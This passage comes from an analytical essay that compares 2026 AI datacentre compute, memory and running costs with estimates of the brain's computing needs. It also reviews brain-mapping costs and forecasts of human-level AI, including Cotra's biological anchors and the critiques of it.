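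LineShine's rating is about a thousandth of Colossus 2's, but the two ratings use different precisions. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026) lists the US government's new machine Lux at 3.17 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2 × 10¹⁹ with 8-bit numbers and 4 × 10¹⁹ with 4-bit numbers, so the same hardware's rating can vary by a factor of 126. LineShine gains much less from lower precision because it has no special circuits for it. In a mixed-precision test, TOP500 measured LineShine at 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, only 3.6 times its 64-bit speed.

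### How much hardware each estimate would take

Dividing the totals for Colossus 2 by its 440,000 chips gives 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 2.15 kilowatts and $81,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the site's other capital costs. The table uses these values to convert five levels of brain compute into hardware, on the assumption that 8-bit arithmetic is precise enough. With 16-bit arithmetic, every hardware figure in the table doubles.

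| FLOP/s needed | At peak speed | At 10% of peak | At 1% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 0.2 chips, 430 watts, $16,000 | 2 chips, 4.3 kilowatts, $160,000 | 20 chips, 43 kilowatts, $1.6 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 200 chips, 430 kilowatts, $16 million | 2,000 chips, 4.3 megawatts, $160 million | 20,000 chips, 43 megawatts, $1.6 billion |
| 10²¹ | 200,000 chips, 430 megawatts, $16 billion | 2 million chips, 4.3 gigawatts, $160 billion | 20 million chips, 43 gigawatts, $1.6 trillion |
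| 10²² | 2 million chips, 4.3 gigawatts, $160 billion | 20 million chips, 43 gigawatts, $1.6 trillion | 200 million chips, 430 gigawatts, $16 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 2 billion chips, 4,300 gigawatts, $160 trillion | 20 billion chips, 43,000 gigawatts, $1,600 trillion | 200 billion chips, 430,000 gigawatts, $16,000 trillion |

The last column uses roughly the utilisation of the largest brain simulations. AI models can do much better.

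Colossus 2 can supply 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if its chips run at peak speed, 2.2 × 10²⁰ if they reach 10 per cent of it, and 2.2 × 10¹⁹ if they reach 1 per cent. It could comfortably meet a requirement of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at any of these speeds, but could meet one of 10²¹ only if its chips reached at least 45 per cent of peak.

A machine with 10²² FLOP/s would need four or five sites like Colossus 2, even at peak speed. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the world total in January. By November, the 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks had 15.8 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026) puts the tracked sites' share of the world's AI compute at 44 per cent in September, which suggests a world total of about 36 million, or 7 × 10²² FLOP/s. The machine would need a seventh of that at peak speed. If the chips ran at 10 per cent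 of peak, all the AI chips in the world would not be enough.

Even if its chips ran at peak speed, a machine that performs 10²⁵ FLOP/s would cost more than the world produces in a year and draw more electricity than all the world's power stations generate on average.

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that growth continued from Colossus 2's level in June 2026, one site would reach 10²² FLOP/s at peak in the autumn of 2027. But planned construction is slower than this trend. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's projections, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, or about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

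A site that is too slow to run a model in real time can still run it more slowly, provided the model fits in its memory. At peak speed, Colossus 2 would take 4.5 seconds to simulate one second of a model that needs 10²² FLOP/s to run in real time, which would be useful for many experiments. For a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP/s, it would take about 76 minutes to simulate a second and more than 4,500 years to simulate a year.

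### Matching the brain and emulating it

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) thinks that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to match the brain, and is over 90 per cent confident that 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. In the table's terms, these are a fifth of one current chip and less than half of Colossus 2, both at peak speed. When he wrote, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s took ten V100 processors costing about $100,000. The same nominal speed now costs about $16,000, including the building, though part of the saving comes from counting 8-bit operations.

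Both judgements assume the right software and concern only arithmetic. At 10 per cent of peak, Colossus 2 could supply only 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. He gives no probability in his summary that this is enough, but it must lie between the two probabilities he states.

We can infer much less about emulation from Carlsmith's probabilities. Since a working emulation would also match the brain, the chance that emulation needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is at least as high as the chance that matching does, and it could be much higher. Someone could accept all of Carlsmith's figures and still expect an emulation to need 10²⁵ FLOP/s.

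Placing the main estimates against Colossus 2 shows the same division:

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Compared with Colossus 2's peak |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's ceiling for matching the brain | 10¹⁵ | 0.00005% |
| Top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10¹⁷ | 0.005% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 0.05% |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, human brain (16-bit) | 10¹⁹ | 0.9% |
| Highest result from scaling up retina networks | 10²⁰ | 5% |
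| Dettmers's minimum | 10²¹ | 45% |
| A seven-layer network for every neuron | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 73% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical compartments | 10²² | 4.5 times |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, small molecules as well | 10²⁵ | 4,500 times |

All the estimates for matching the brain fit within the capacity of the 2026 machines, although the highest would need very efficient software. The seven-layer network is more feasible than its 73 per cent figure suggests, because it consists of the regular arithmetic that AI chips do best.

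The 2007 Oxford workshop favoured a range of detail for emulation that runs from spiking neurons to small molecules, and one site has enough computing power only for the bottom of that range. A large programme could run the electrical model, as could a single operator willing to run it slower than real time. If emulation also needs the chemistry, no amount of spending on chips like those of 2026 would produce a machine that runs in real time.

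### Memory and the speed of reading it

A common objection to such comparisons is that peak FLOP/s does not reflect how a computer is built. The first test is whether the computer's memory can hold the data for a brain's synapses.

AI chips have a limited amount of very fast memory beside the processor. According to *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips has 14 to 20 terabytes of it, depending on the model. Colossus 2 would therefore have about 110,000 terabytes. The next table shows how many 288-gigabyte chips a brain's synapses would fill.

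| Bytes per synapse | 10¹⁴ synapses | 10¹⁵ synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the weight alone) | 100 terabytes, 350 chips | 1,000 terabytes, 3,500 chips |
| 8 (the weight, and where the synapse leads) | 800 terabytes, 2,800 chips | 8,000 terabytes, 28,000 chips |
| 27 (as much as the smallest LineShine setup had) | 2,700 terabytes, 9,400 chips | 27,000 terabytes, 94,000 chips |

Every case fits on one site, and even the largest would take a quarter of Colossus 2's memory. For a model that stores each synapse, though, memory can determine how many chips the machine needs. If such a model needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one chip could do the arithmetic, but storing 10¹⁵ synapses at eight bytes each would take 28,000 chips, which cost about $2.3 billion and draw 60 megawatts.

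The synapses could also be stored in slower memory. According to Feng and colleagues, each LineShine node has 512 gigabytes of ordinary memory as well as 64 gigabytes of the fast kind. The machine's 22,680 nodes have about 13,000 terabytes in total, so it could hold a complete human set of 10¹⁵ synapses at 13 bytes each, if the data were available.

None of this applies directly to a machine that only has to match the brain's abilities. Nobody knows the minimum number of stored numbers such a machine would need. It might be far fewer than the brain has synapses, or human abilities might depend on having that many.

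The second test is how fast the machine can read its memory. TOP500 also publishes results for HPCG, a benchmark that fetches scattered data much more than Linpack does. LineShine is the world's fastest machine on HPCG too, but it reaches only 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 1 per cent of its Linpack speed. The human-size brain simulation ran at about the same speed on four-fifths of the machine, so the simulation's low utilisation is normal for calculations of this kind.

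Utilisation could be lower still on AI chips. The newest Nvidia chips read memory about as fast as a LineShine node, at roughly 8 × 10¹² bytes per second, but their peak arithmetic speed is about 40 times as high. At 12 bytes and two operations per synapse, as in the LineShine calculation, such a chip can use only 0.03 per cent of its 8-bit speed. The 1 per cent column in the hardware table therefore overstates the usable speed for a program of this kind.

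The site may still be large enough, because the model may not need many operations. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses each second. Reading 12 bytes for each spike takes 1.2 × 10¹⁶ bytes per second, which 1,500 chips could supply at full memory speed. Scattered reads waste bandwidth, so real programs would need more chips, but Colossus 2 has nearly 300 times that number.

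A program that updates every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds has to read the whole model from memory each time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 1,000 to 3,000 terabytes for a human brain, so the program would have to move 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ bytes per second. About 4,000 chips could do the arithmetic, but moving the data would take 1.3 million to 3.8 million chips, three to nine times as many as Colossus 2 has. One site could therefore run the model only slower than real time, or with software that skips idle synapses.

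The site is probably big enough for a spiking model of the whole brain. But sending spikes between chips adds delays, and no one has demonstrated such a model running in real time.

### Whether such a machine would cost too much to run

A machine that can be built may still be too expensive to run. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) considers whether AI could do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expected hardware to become no more than a hundred times more cost-efficient within 15 years, and gave a 16 per cent chance that running costs would fall below $25 an hour by 2043, assuming researchers had solved the software problems.

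Current costs make it possible to check this. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI datacentre costs $8.5 billion a year, counting equipment, buildings, electricity, staff and the cost of capital. That is about $970 an hour for each megawatt. At the efficiency of Colossus 2's first chips, a megawatt supplies 2.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which gives these hourly costs:

| FLOP/s needed | Cost per hour at peak speed | At 10% of peak | At 1% of peak |
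|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $0.42 | $4.20 | $42 |
| 10¹⁸ | $420 | $4,200 | $42,000 |
| 10²⁰ | $42,000 | $420,000 | $4.2 million |
| 10²¹ | $420,000 | $4.2 million | $42 million |

If the brain's work takes 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that the cost is far too high. At peak speed, it is 1,700 to 17,000 times their limit, and another hundredfold reduction would still leave it at 17 to 170 times the limit. Electricity alone for 10²⁰ FLOP/s costs about $4,000 an hour at the average industrial price Epoch AI uses, so the cost would exceed their limit even if the hardware were free.

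But $25 an hour already buys 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at peak speed, 60 times Carlsmith's best guess. The objection therefore depends mostly on the estimate of the brain's computing power and much less on hardware prices. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are very unsure of that estimate. They give an 80 per cent chance that human-level AI needs computing power within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, so their range extends down to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

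The hourly figures depend on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch AI's yearly cost rises to about $13 billion if servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. Both changes are small compared with a disagreement over a factor of 100,000.

Memory could be a more serious problem for a model that stores every synapse. The 350 chips that hold 10¹⁴ one-byte weights cost about $730 an hour, however little arithmetic they do. AI companies spread this kind of cost over many users by serving them all from one copy of a model. Copies of an emulated person could share weights this way only if they didn't learn, since learning would change each copy's synapses differently.

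The $25 test is also about replacing human labour on a large scale. A single machine that ran at 10²¹ FLOP/s all year would cost about $3.7 billion. A large company could afford that for research, even if it could never rent the machine out at a profit.

### The Manhattan Project as a measure

Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene each cost about as much as the Manhattan Project, which came to between $30 billion and $50 billion in today's money. The two scales in the question, a datacentre and a Manhattan Project, can therefore now cost about the same in real terms, even when one operator builds the datacentre at a single site.

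Colossus 2, a single site, took about 16 months to reach its present size. Its whole cost is about 0.12 per cent of a year's US output, compared with 0.4 per cent for the Manhattan Project in its peak year.

The AI industry's total investment passed the Manhattan Project's peak share of US output some time ago. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI datacentres, hardware and networking came to 1.4 per cent of US output in the first quarter of 2026, three and a half times that peak. The estimate is approximate because Epoch AI counts all spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend as AI spending, which may include some ordinary business equipment.

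The large firms' own accounts support this. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at over $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, with $720 billion to $740 billion expected for the full year. At the third-quarter rate, the four together spend the price of a Colossus 2 every 16 days. Some of this money is not spent on AI, and some is spent outside the United States. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) reports a consensus forecast that the largest cloud companies' spending will equal about 3 per cent of US output each year from 2027 to 2029.

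SpaceX's plans may soon exceed the Manhattan Project by either measure. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language article citing the *Financial Times*, says the company plans to spend $278 billion in 2027 on its Colossus datacentres in Tennessee. At current prices, that would buy a peak of 1.7 × 10²² FLOP/s. The plan is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's projection that the total cost of Colossus 2 will reach only $58 billion in early 2027, and SpaceX could still cut the budget.

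AI computing is still less centrally organised than the Manhattan Project, in which one government programme decided what to build and paid for all of it. Today several companies build separate sites for their own customers, and according to TOP500, five US companies owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Government machines are small by comparison. Lux, the first dedicated supercomputer of the Genesis Mission, has less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's 8-bit speed. A US executive order of November 2025 set up the mission as a "dedicated, coordinated national effort" in AI for science.

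A state could buy more hardware or combine what companies already have. Epoch AI argues that a unified national project could speed up AI development considerably while costing a smaller share of output each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. But for running a brain model, this would make a difference only within a fairly narrow range of estimates. One existing site could already do the arithmetic if a brain needs less than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, while if it needs 10²⁵, even a thousand years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of output would not buy enough of today's chips. A single year's spending at that share would buy about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s at peak speed, and all the sites Epoch AI tracks add up to about 3 × 10²².

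Combining sites also works better for some calculations than others. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a model whose parts all exchange spikes every millisecond can't run in real time across datacentres in different states. Engineers would have to divide the model so that only connections with long natural delays ran between sites.

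## From a large enough machine to human-level AI

A machine fast enough to do a brain's work still needs the right software. One way to get it is to copy a brain, which takes a map of the brain's wiring and enough data on its neurons for a model to behave like the original. The map would probably cost more than the computer. The other way is to train a model, as AI companies do now. By most estimates of the brain's computing power, training has already used more computation than a human brain performs in a lifetime.

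### What a map of a human brain would cost

To map a brain, technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from one image to the next. People then correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading.

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that the first human connectome would cost about a hundred billion dollars and later ones tens of billions each. He extrapolates by simply multiplying his estimate for the first mouse connectome by 1,000. That estimate is a few hundred million dollars and assumes that software does nearly all the proofreading. The summary of the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues also gives $100 billion for a human connectome, but only as a budget threshold on a graph.

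Scaling the cost of a mouse connectome by neuron count may underestimate the cost of a human one. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 2,400 times the volume, and the amount of scanning depends on volume. If a mouse connectome costs $200 million, scaling by volume gives $480 billion for a human one. Buying thousands of identical microscopes should lower the price, though nobody knows by how much.

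Estimating the cost from the number of microscopes needed gives a similar range. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 20 of the fastest electron microscopes, which scan with 91 beams at once, would take about four years to scan a mouse brain. At that rate, a human brain would take 192,000 machine-years. They also cite an estimate that scanning a human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 microscopes. Advanced instruments cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so buying 30,000 would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them would cost about as much again every three to five years.

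Proofreading has been the larger expense so far. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, estimated $200 million to $300 million for imaging a mouse brain and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading it. One mistake by the tracing software can cut a neuron in two or join it to its neighbour, and the software has to follow an axon one millimetre long correctly through about 50,000 images.

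Expert reviewers working on a cubic millimetre of human cortex spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take 3 × 10¹¹ hours, or about 150 million working years. Google's PATHFINDER, a program that learned from thousands of corrected neurons which shapes are plausible, reduces the work about 80-fold. That still leaves almost two million working years, enough to occupy the Manhattan Project's peak workforce of 125,000 people for 15 years. The tiny granule cells that make up most of the brain's neurons should take less time, but the $100 billion estimate clearly depends on software that needs almost no human help.

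The next table shows what a human connectome would cost at different prices per neuron.

| Cost per neuron | Basis | Cost for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500 | First worm connectome, 1986 | $1,400 trillion |
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone, for rodents | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent work on small animals | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | Projection for 2030 | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Price needed for a $1 billion human connectome | $0.9 billion |

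The price fell 165-fold in nearly four decades, or about tenfold every 17 years. Reaching $1 by 2030 would take another hundredfold drop in a few years, so the projection relies on new methods rather than the past trend.

In expansion microscopy, one of these methods, technicians soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to up to 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. Another is barcoding, in which each neuron makes its own combination of proteins and appears in its own colour. Software can then recognise the same neuron on both sides of a damaged slice. Both methods work in small samples, but nobody has tried expansion microscopy on anything close to the size of a human brain.

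The images would also take up an enormous amount of storage. The web version of *Research Report* (2025) gives 1 to 1.4 zettabytes for a human brain. This is half the figure in the full version, which assumes two bytes for each point in the image. The finished map would take up only about two petabytes, roughly a millionth as much as the images. That estimate comes from the memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which assumes 170 trillion synapses and about 100 bits to describe each one.

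At $100 billion, the map would cost nearly three times as much as Colossus 2 and almost as much as the Manhattan Project's peak share of a year's US output. On this route, the mapping may be the part that needs a national programme. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so such a programme would have to start almost from nothing.

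### What a scan leaves out

An electron microscope shows the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. It can't distinguish most of the receptors at a synapse or the ion channels in a membrane, which affect how strongly a synapse acts and how easily a neuron fires. Expansion microscopy can add some of this information by swelling the tissue and marking chosen proteins with dyes, about 20 of them so far. A scan of dead tissue also can't show how synapses change with experience, which a model must reproduce to learn.

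A wiring map can leave out much of how neurons communicate, as research on the worm *C. elegans* shows. Researchers have mapped the wiring of about ten worms. In 2023 Randi and colleagues activated neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often did not follow the routes predicted from the wiring, because some neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses.

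Modellers therefore need recordings of living neurons to fit the model, which means adjusting its settings until its neurons respond as the real ones do. A fairly simple neuron model has 100 to 10,000 settings, so a model of a human brain would have roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵. Some neurons of the same type may be able to share settings, but modellers would still have to find out which ones.

The recordings are much further from human scale than the scanning is. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that researchers can record about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago. The best optical methods now record about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 2 × 10⁷ measurements per second. Schons calculates that a human brain would need 1.7 × 10¹³ per second, at 200 for each neuron. The 2025 summary says that data-collection capabilities have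 grown about fivefold per decade, and at that rate closing the gap would take some 85 years.

Even that may be optimistic. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of one or two millimetres, and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

Some researchers propose learning how brain structure relates to activity in small animals, where both can be measured, and then using that relationship to predict how neurons in larger brains behave from scans alone. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same animal's brain. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and proofreading of the scan was still unfinished in early 2026. Nobody knows whether rules learned from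 a fish would hold for a person.

Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons could take three to eight years and about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The human figure is lower than his estimate for the human connectome alone, so scanning would have to become several times cheaper first. He says the costs could easily be ten times as high, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer. The neuroscientists in the memory survey gave a median date of around 2125 for a human emulation.

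Schons expects researchers to combine data from many people, so the first human emulation would probably be a generic brain rather than a copy of one person. If the combined wiring didn't preserve anybody's knowledge, the emulation might have to learn to speak and read. Its makers would then need a good model of learning and a machine fast enough for the emulation to learn in a reasonable time.

### A human lifetime as a training run

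Training an AI doesn't require the map, but it does require compute. If we count growing up as the brain's training, as in the comparison with GPT-3, a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second uses 10²⁴ operations over 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years.

AI companies have already passed this figure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that Elon Musk's AI company used about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, released in 2025. Those totals equal about 20 and 500 lifetimes of brain computation, though the comparison depends heavily on the estimate for the brain, as the table shows.

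| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 10⁹ seconds | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training | Time for one lifetime on Colossus 2 at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 5 seconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 8 minutes |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 13 hours |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.0005 | 14 years |

Grok 4 could not do everything a 32-year-old can. If a lifetime of computation is enough for a person, one possible explanation for the difference is that the brain does more computing than Carlsmith estimates. But for 32 years of brain computation to exceed the computation used to train Grok 4, the brain would have to perform more than 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, five times the top of his mechanistic range.

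Another possibility is that hundreds of millions of years of evolution give a baby's brain a large head start over a computer that begins with random numbers. But the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, while storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses takes about 60 terabytes. The genome therefore can't specify most of an adult's synapses, although it could specify a very good way of learning them.

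Steven Byrnes, one of the critics of Cannell's wire calculation, argued for the lifetime figure in *Brain-Inspired AGI and the "Lifetime Anchor"* (2021). He expects human-level AI to come from a learning algorithm similar to the brain's. In his view, evolution had to search for this algorithm, but engineers can find it through research without repeating that search. Training would then take roughly as much computation as a brain does in a human lifetime. He thinks companies have exceeded that amount without matching a person because they are using different algorithms.

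This explanation is reasonable but hard to test, because a supporter can blame any disappointing training run on the missing algorithm. If Byrnes is right, computing power is no longer the obstacle, and progress depends on discovering that algorithm, which could happen next year or in fifty years.

Even with enough operations in total, a machine may not be able to fit 32 years of learning into eight minutes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that people learn many skills by trying something, seeing the result and trying again, and that each attempt depends on the one before. They estimate a 40 per cent chance that, by 2043, researchers will find a way for human-level AI to learn faster than people, assuming the other algorithms it needs exist. Simulated practice avoids the problem where a good simulator exists, as it did for Go, but there is none for running a business.

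### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known attempt to turn brain estimates into a date is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. She estimated how much computation training such a system would take, how fast the available computation was growing, and when there would be enough to train one.

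An "anchor" is a biological quantity used in place of the unknown amount of training. Anchors range from the lifetime calculation to the computation in all the animal brains that have ever existed, which is more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP. This figure counts only nematode worms, because they are so numerous that other animals hardly change the total.

The anchors in between start from Carlsmith's kind of estimate. Cotra assumed that a human-level model would need about as much running compute as a brain, within a factor of ten or so, and calculated the training from that:

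Training FLOP = running FLOP/s × seconds per training example × number of examples

The middle term is the horizon, the time a system has to act before it finds out how well it did. The horizon is about a second for predicting a word and might be months for managing a project. If a model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ examples, training takes 10³¹ FLOP when each example lasts a second and almost 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP when each lasts an hour.

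The brain estimate affects the training estimate twice, because a larger model needs more computation for each example and also needs more examples. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the size of the model, a brain estimate that is ten times too high makes the training estimate a hundred times too high.

Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft, and his main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach. In the review, partly reproduced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, he argued that the anchors are rival theories about what it takes to build a mind and at most one can be right, so a weighted average can produce a value that none of them supports.

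Averaging the anchors made little difference to the forecast date. Alexander notes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a review of the forecast six years later, that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Using only the human brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

### Why the date was too late

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In 2022 she moved her estimate to 2040, and by 2026 many forecasters expected human-level AI even sooner. Alexander attributes most of the change to one input.

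"Effective" compute grows when companies spend more on better chips and when researchers find algorithms that need fewer operations for the same result. Multiplying the growth from each source gives the total growth. A 2025 review by John Crox compared the growth rates in Cotra's model, and in an update by Tom Davidson, with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. The forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold a year.

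Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. Alexander describes the gap to human-level AI in the model as about twelve orders of magnitude, which puts the requirement near 10³⁵ FLOP.

| Growth per year | Years to grow 10¹²-fold | Year reached, starting in 2020 | Extra years if the target is 100 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 | 4 |
| 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 | 2 |

The full models give somewhat different dates because their growth rates change over time. Davidson's model gave 2043, and Crox gets 2030 when he reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. In both cases, the date depends far more on the growth rate than on the estimate for the brain. A tenfold error in the brain estimate, even counted twice, moves the date by two to four years, while the error in the growth rate moved it by more than a decade.

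Cotra and Davidson's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year when the actual rate was about 200 per cent. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, halved every 16 months, a gain of 68 per cent a year. She lowered that rate because she thought researchers would find it harder to improve a general system than to improve a score on one narrow test. But Alexander says later research suggested that progress is slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the best improvements, and faster on hard ones.

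Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. She still gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as those many people now expect. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

These corrections address how fast computation grew, but not how much of it human-level AI needs. Alexander thinks Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression, not a measurement. The 2030 date can't be checked yet either. If the target turns out to be 10³⁰ or 10⁴⁰, the corrected model will also be wrong.

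### How the earlier forecasts did

Forecasts from the 1970s to the 1990s were mostly about the computing power needed to run a human-level AI. Supercomputers reached Moravec's first figure for the brain, 10¹² calculations per second, in the late 1990s, about 25 years after he proposed it. Nobody then had the software to make one think like a person.

In 1998 he predicted that cheap machines would reach his later figure, 10¹⁴ instructions per second, in the 2020s. His hardware forecast was good. At Colossus 2's prices, 10¹⁴ 8-bit FLOP/s costs about $1,600, although these operations are simpler than the instructions he had in mind.

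Kurzweil's forecast was much too optimistic. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he expected a $1,000 computer to match his figure for the brain, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, by 2019. In 2026, that speed costs about $320,000 at Colossus 2's prices, more than 100 times what he predicted, after adjusting for inflation. His best-known prediction, that a computer will pass for a human in conversation by 2029, has not reached its deadline. In his demanding version of this test, expert judges question the machine for hours.

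Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that software would take extra work, but they expected it fairly soon after the hardware. Neither allowed for how much computation it would take to produce the software. A V100, a chip released in 2017, matches Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, but it would take about 160,000 years to perform the operations in Grok 4's training. A cheap computer as fast as a brain was therefore not enough, because companies needed hundreds of thousands of chips working together to train a model, even if one chip could run it.

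A high estimate of the brain's computing power can also make a forecast too pessimistic, though it isn't always the main reason for the pessimism. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, who use one of the higher estimates, give a 0.4 per cent chance that AI will do nearly all human work at human cost or less by 2043. They multiply ten probabilities, including 60 per cent for finding the algorithms, 60 per cent for cheap, capable robots and 70 per cent for avoiding disruption by war. The probability that depends most directly on the brain estimate is the 16 per cent they give for running costs being low enough. Raising it to 100 per cent brings the total only to 2.5 per cent, and also assuming that enough chips and power stations will be built brings it to 5.4 per cent.

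Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps is risky, because success in one step often makes success in others more likely. They say each of their probabilities already assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. But an AI that could do most research might speed up work on robots and chips by more than they allow for.

### Whether the brain is the wrong place to look

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejects this kind of forecast. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that an engineered mind won't use computation the way a brain does, so the amount a brain uses is a poor guide to the amount an AI will need. Nobody in 1900 could have used a bird's energy consumption to predict when people would build an aeroplane, or how much fuel it would burn. People still had to learn how to build one, and that knowledge can change the resources needed by any factor.

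He also expected new methods to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. If existing methods would not succeed until the 2050s, researchers would have decades to find better ones, so AI would probably arrive sooner.

Alexander replies that no such change has happened. Since 2020, AI has improved mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, much as Cotra assumed. The main surprise was that from about 2024 models improved by working on a problem for longer before answering, and he doesn't think this is a new paradigm. He agrees that Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date, but says the date looks earlier because the existing approach progressed faster than Cotra expected.

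*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) replies that Yudkowsky's point about method still stands. It argues that the hard part is estimating how much computation human-level AI needs, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It notes that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has praised her model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates and kept the rest.

The blogger Nostalgebraist complained instead that the model was a complicated way of restating the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If computation grows exponentially for long enough, it will pass any target, even the enormous one based on evolution. He also noticed that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single paper, which turned out to be the more important weakness.

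Yudkowsky's argument is strongest against using the brain to predict how much computation human-level AI will need. The way neurons work doesn't rule out a far more efficient design, or guarantee that engineers will find one as good as the brain's. The argument is weaker against using the brain as evidence of what is possible. A human brain runs on 20 watts and learns from one lifetime's experience, so some physical system can do both. An upper limit on the brain's computing also gives some indication of how much a good enough design would need, but this helps a forecaster only if they also know how long it will take to find that design.

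### What current models do, and what they use

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In METR's 2026 results, this length was about four minutes for GPT-4 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measurements above that length.

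On METR's evidence, the best models can often do the hour of complex programming that Carlsmith gave as an example of matching the brain.

But a model that succeeds only half the time is less reliable than a company would accept from a programmer doing important work. The tasks also have clear goals and answers that METR can score, unlike much of what people do in a job, and none of them involve physical work. A person also keeps learning on the job, while a model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so it has to rely on notes or the text in its input.

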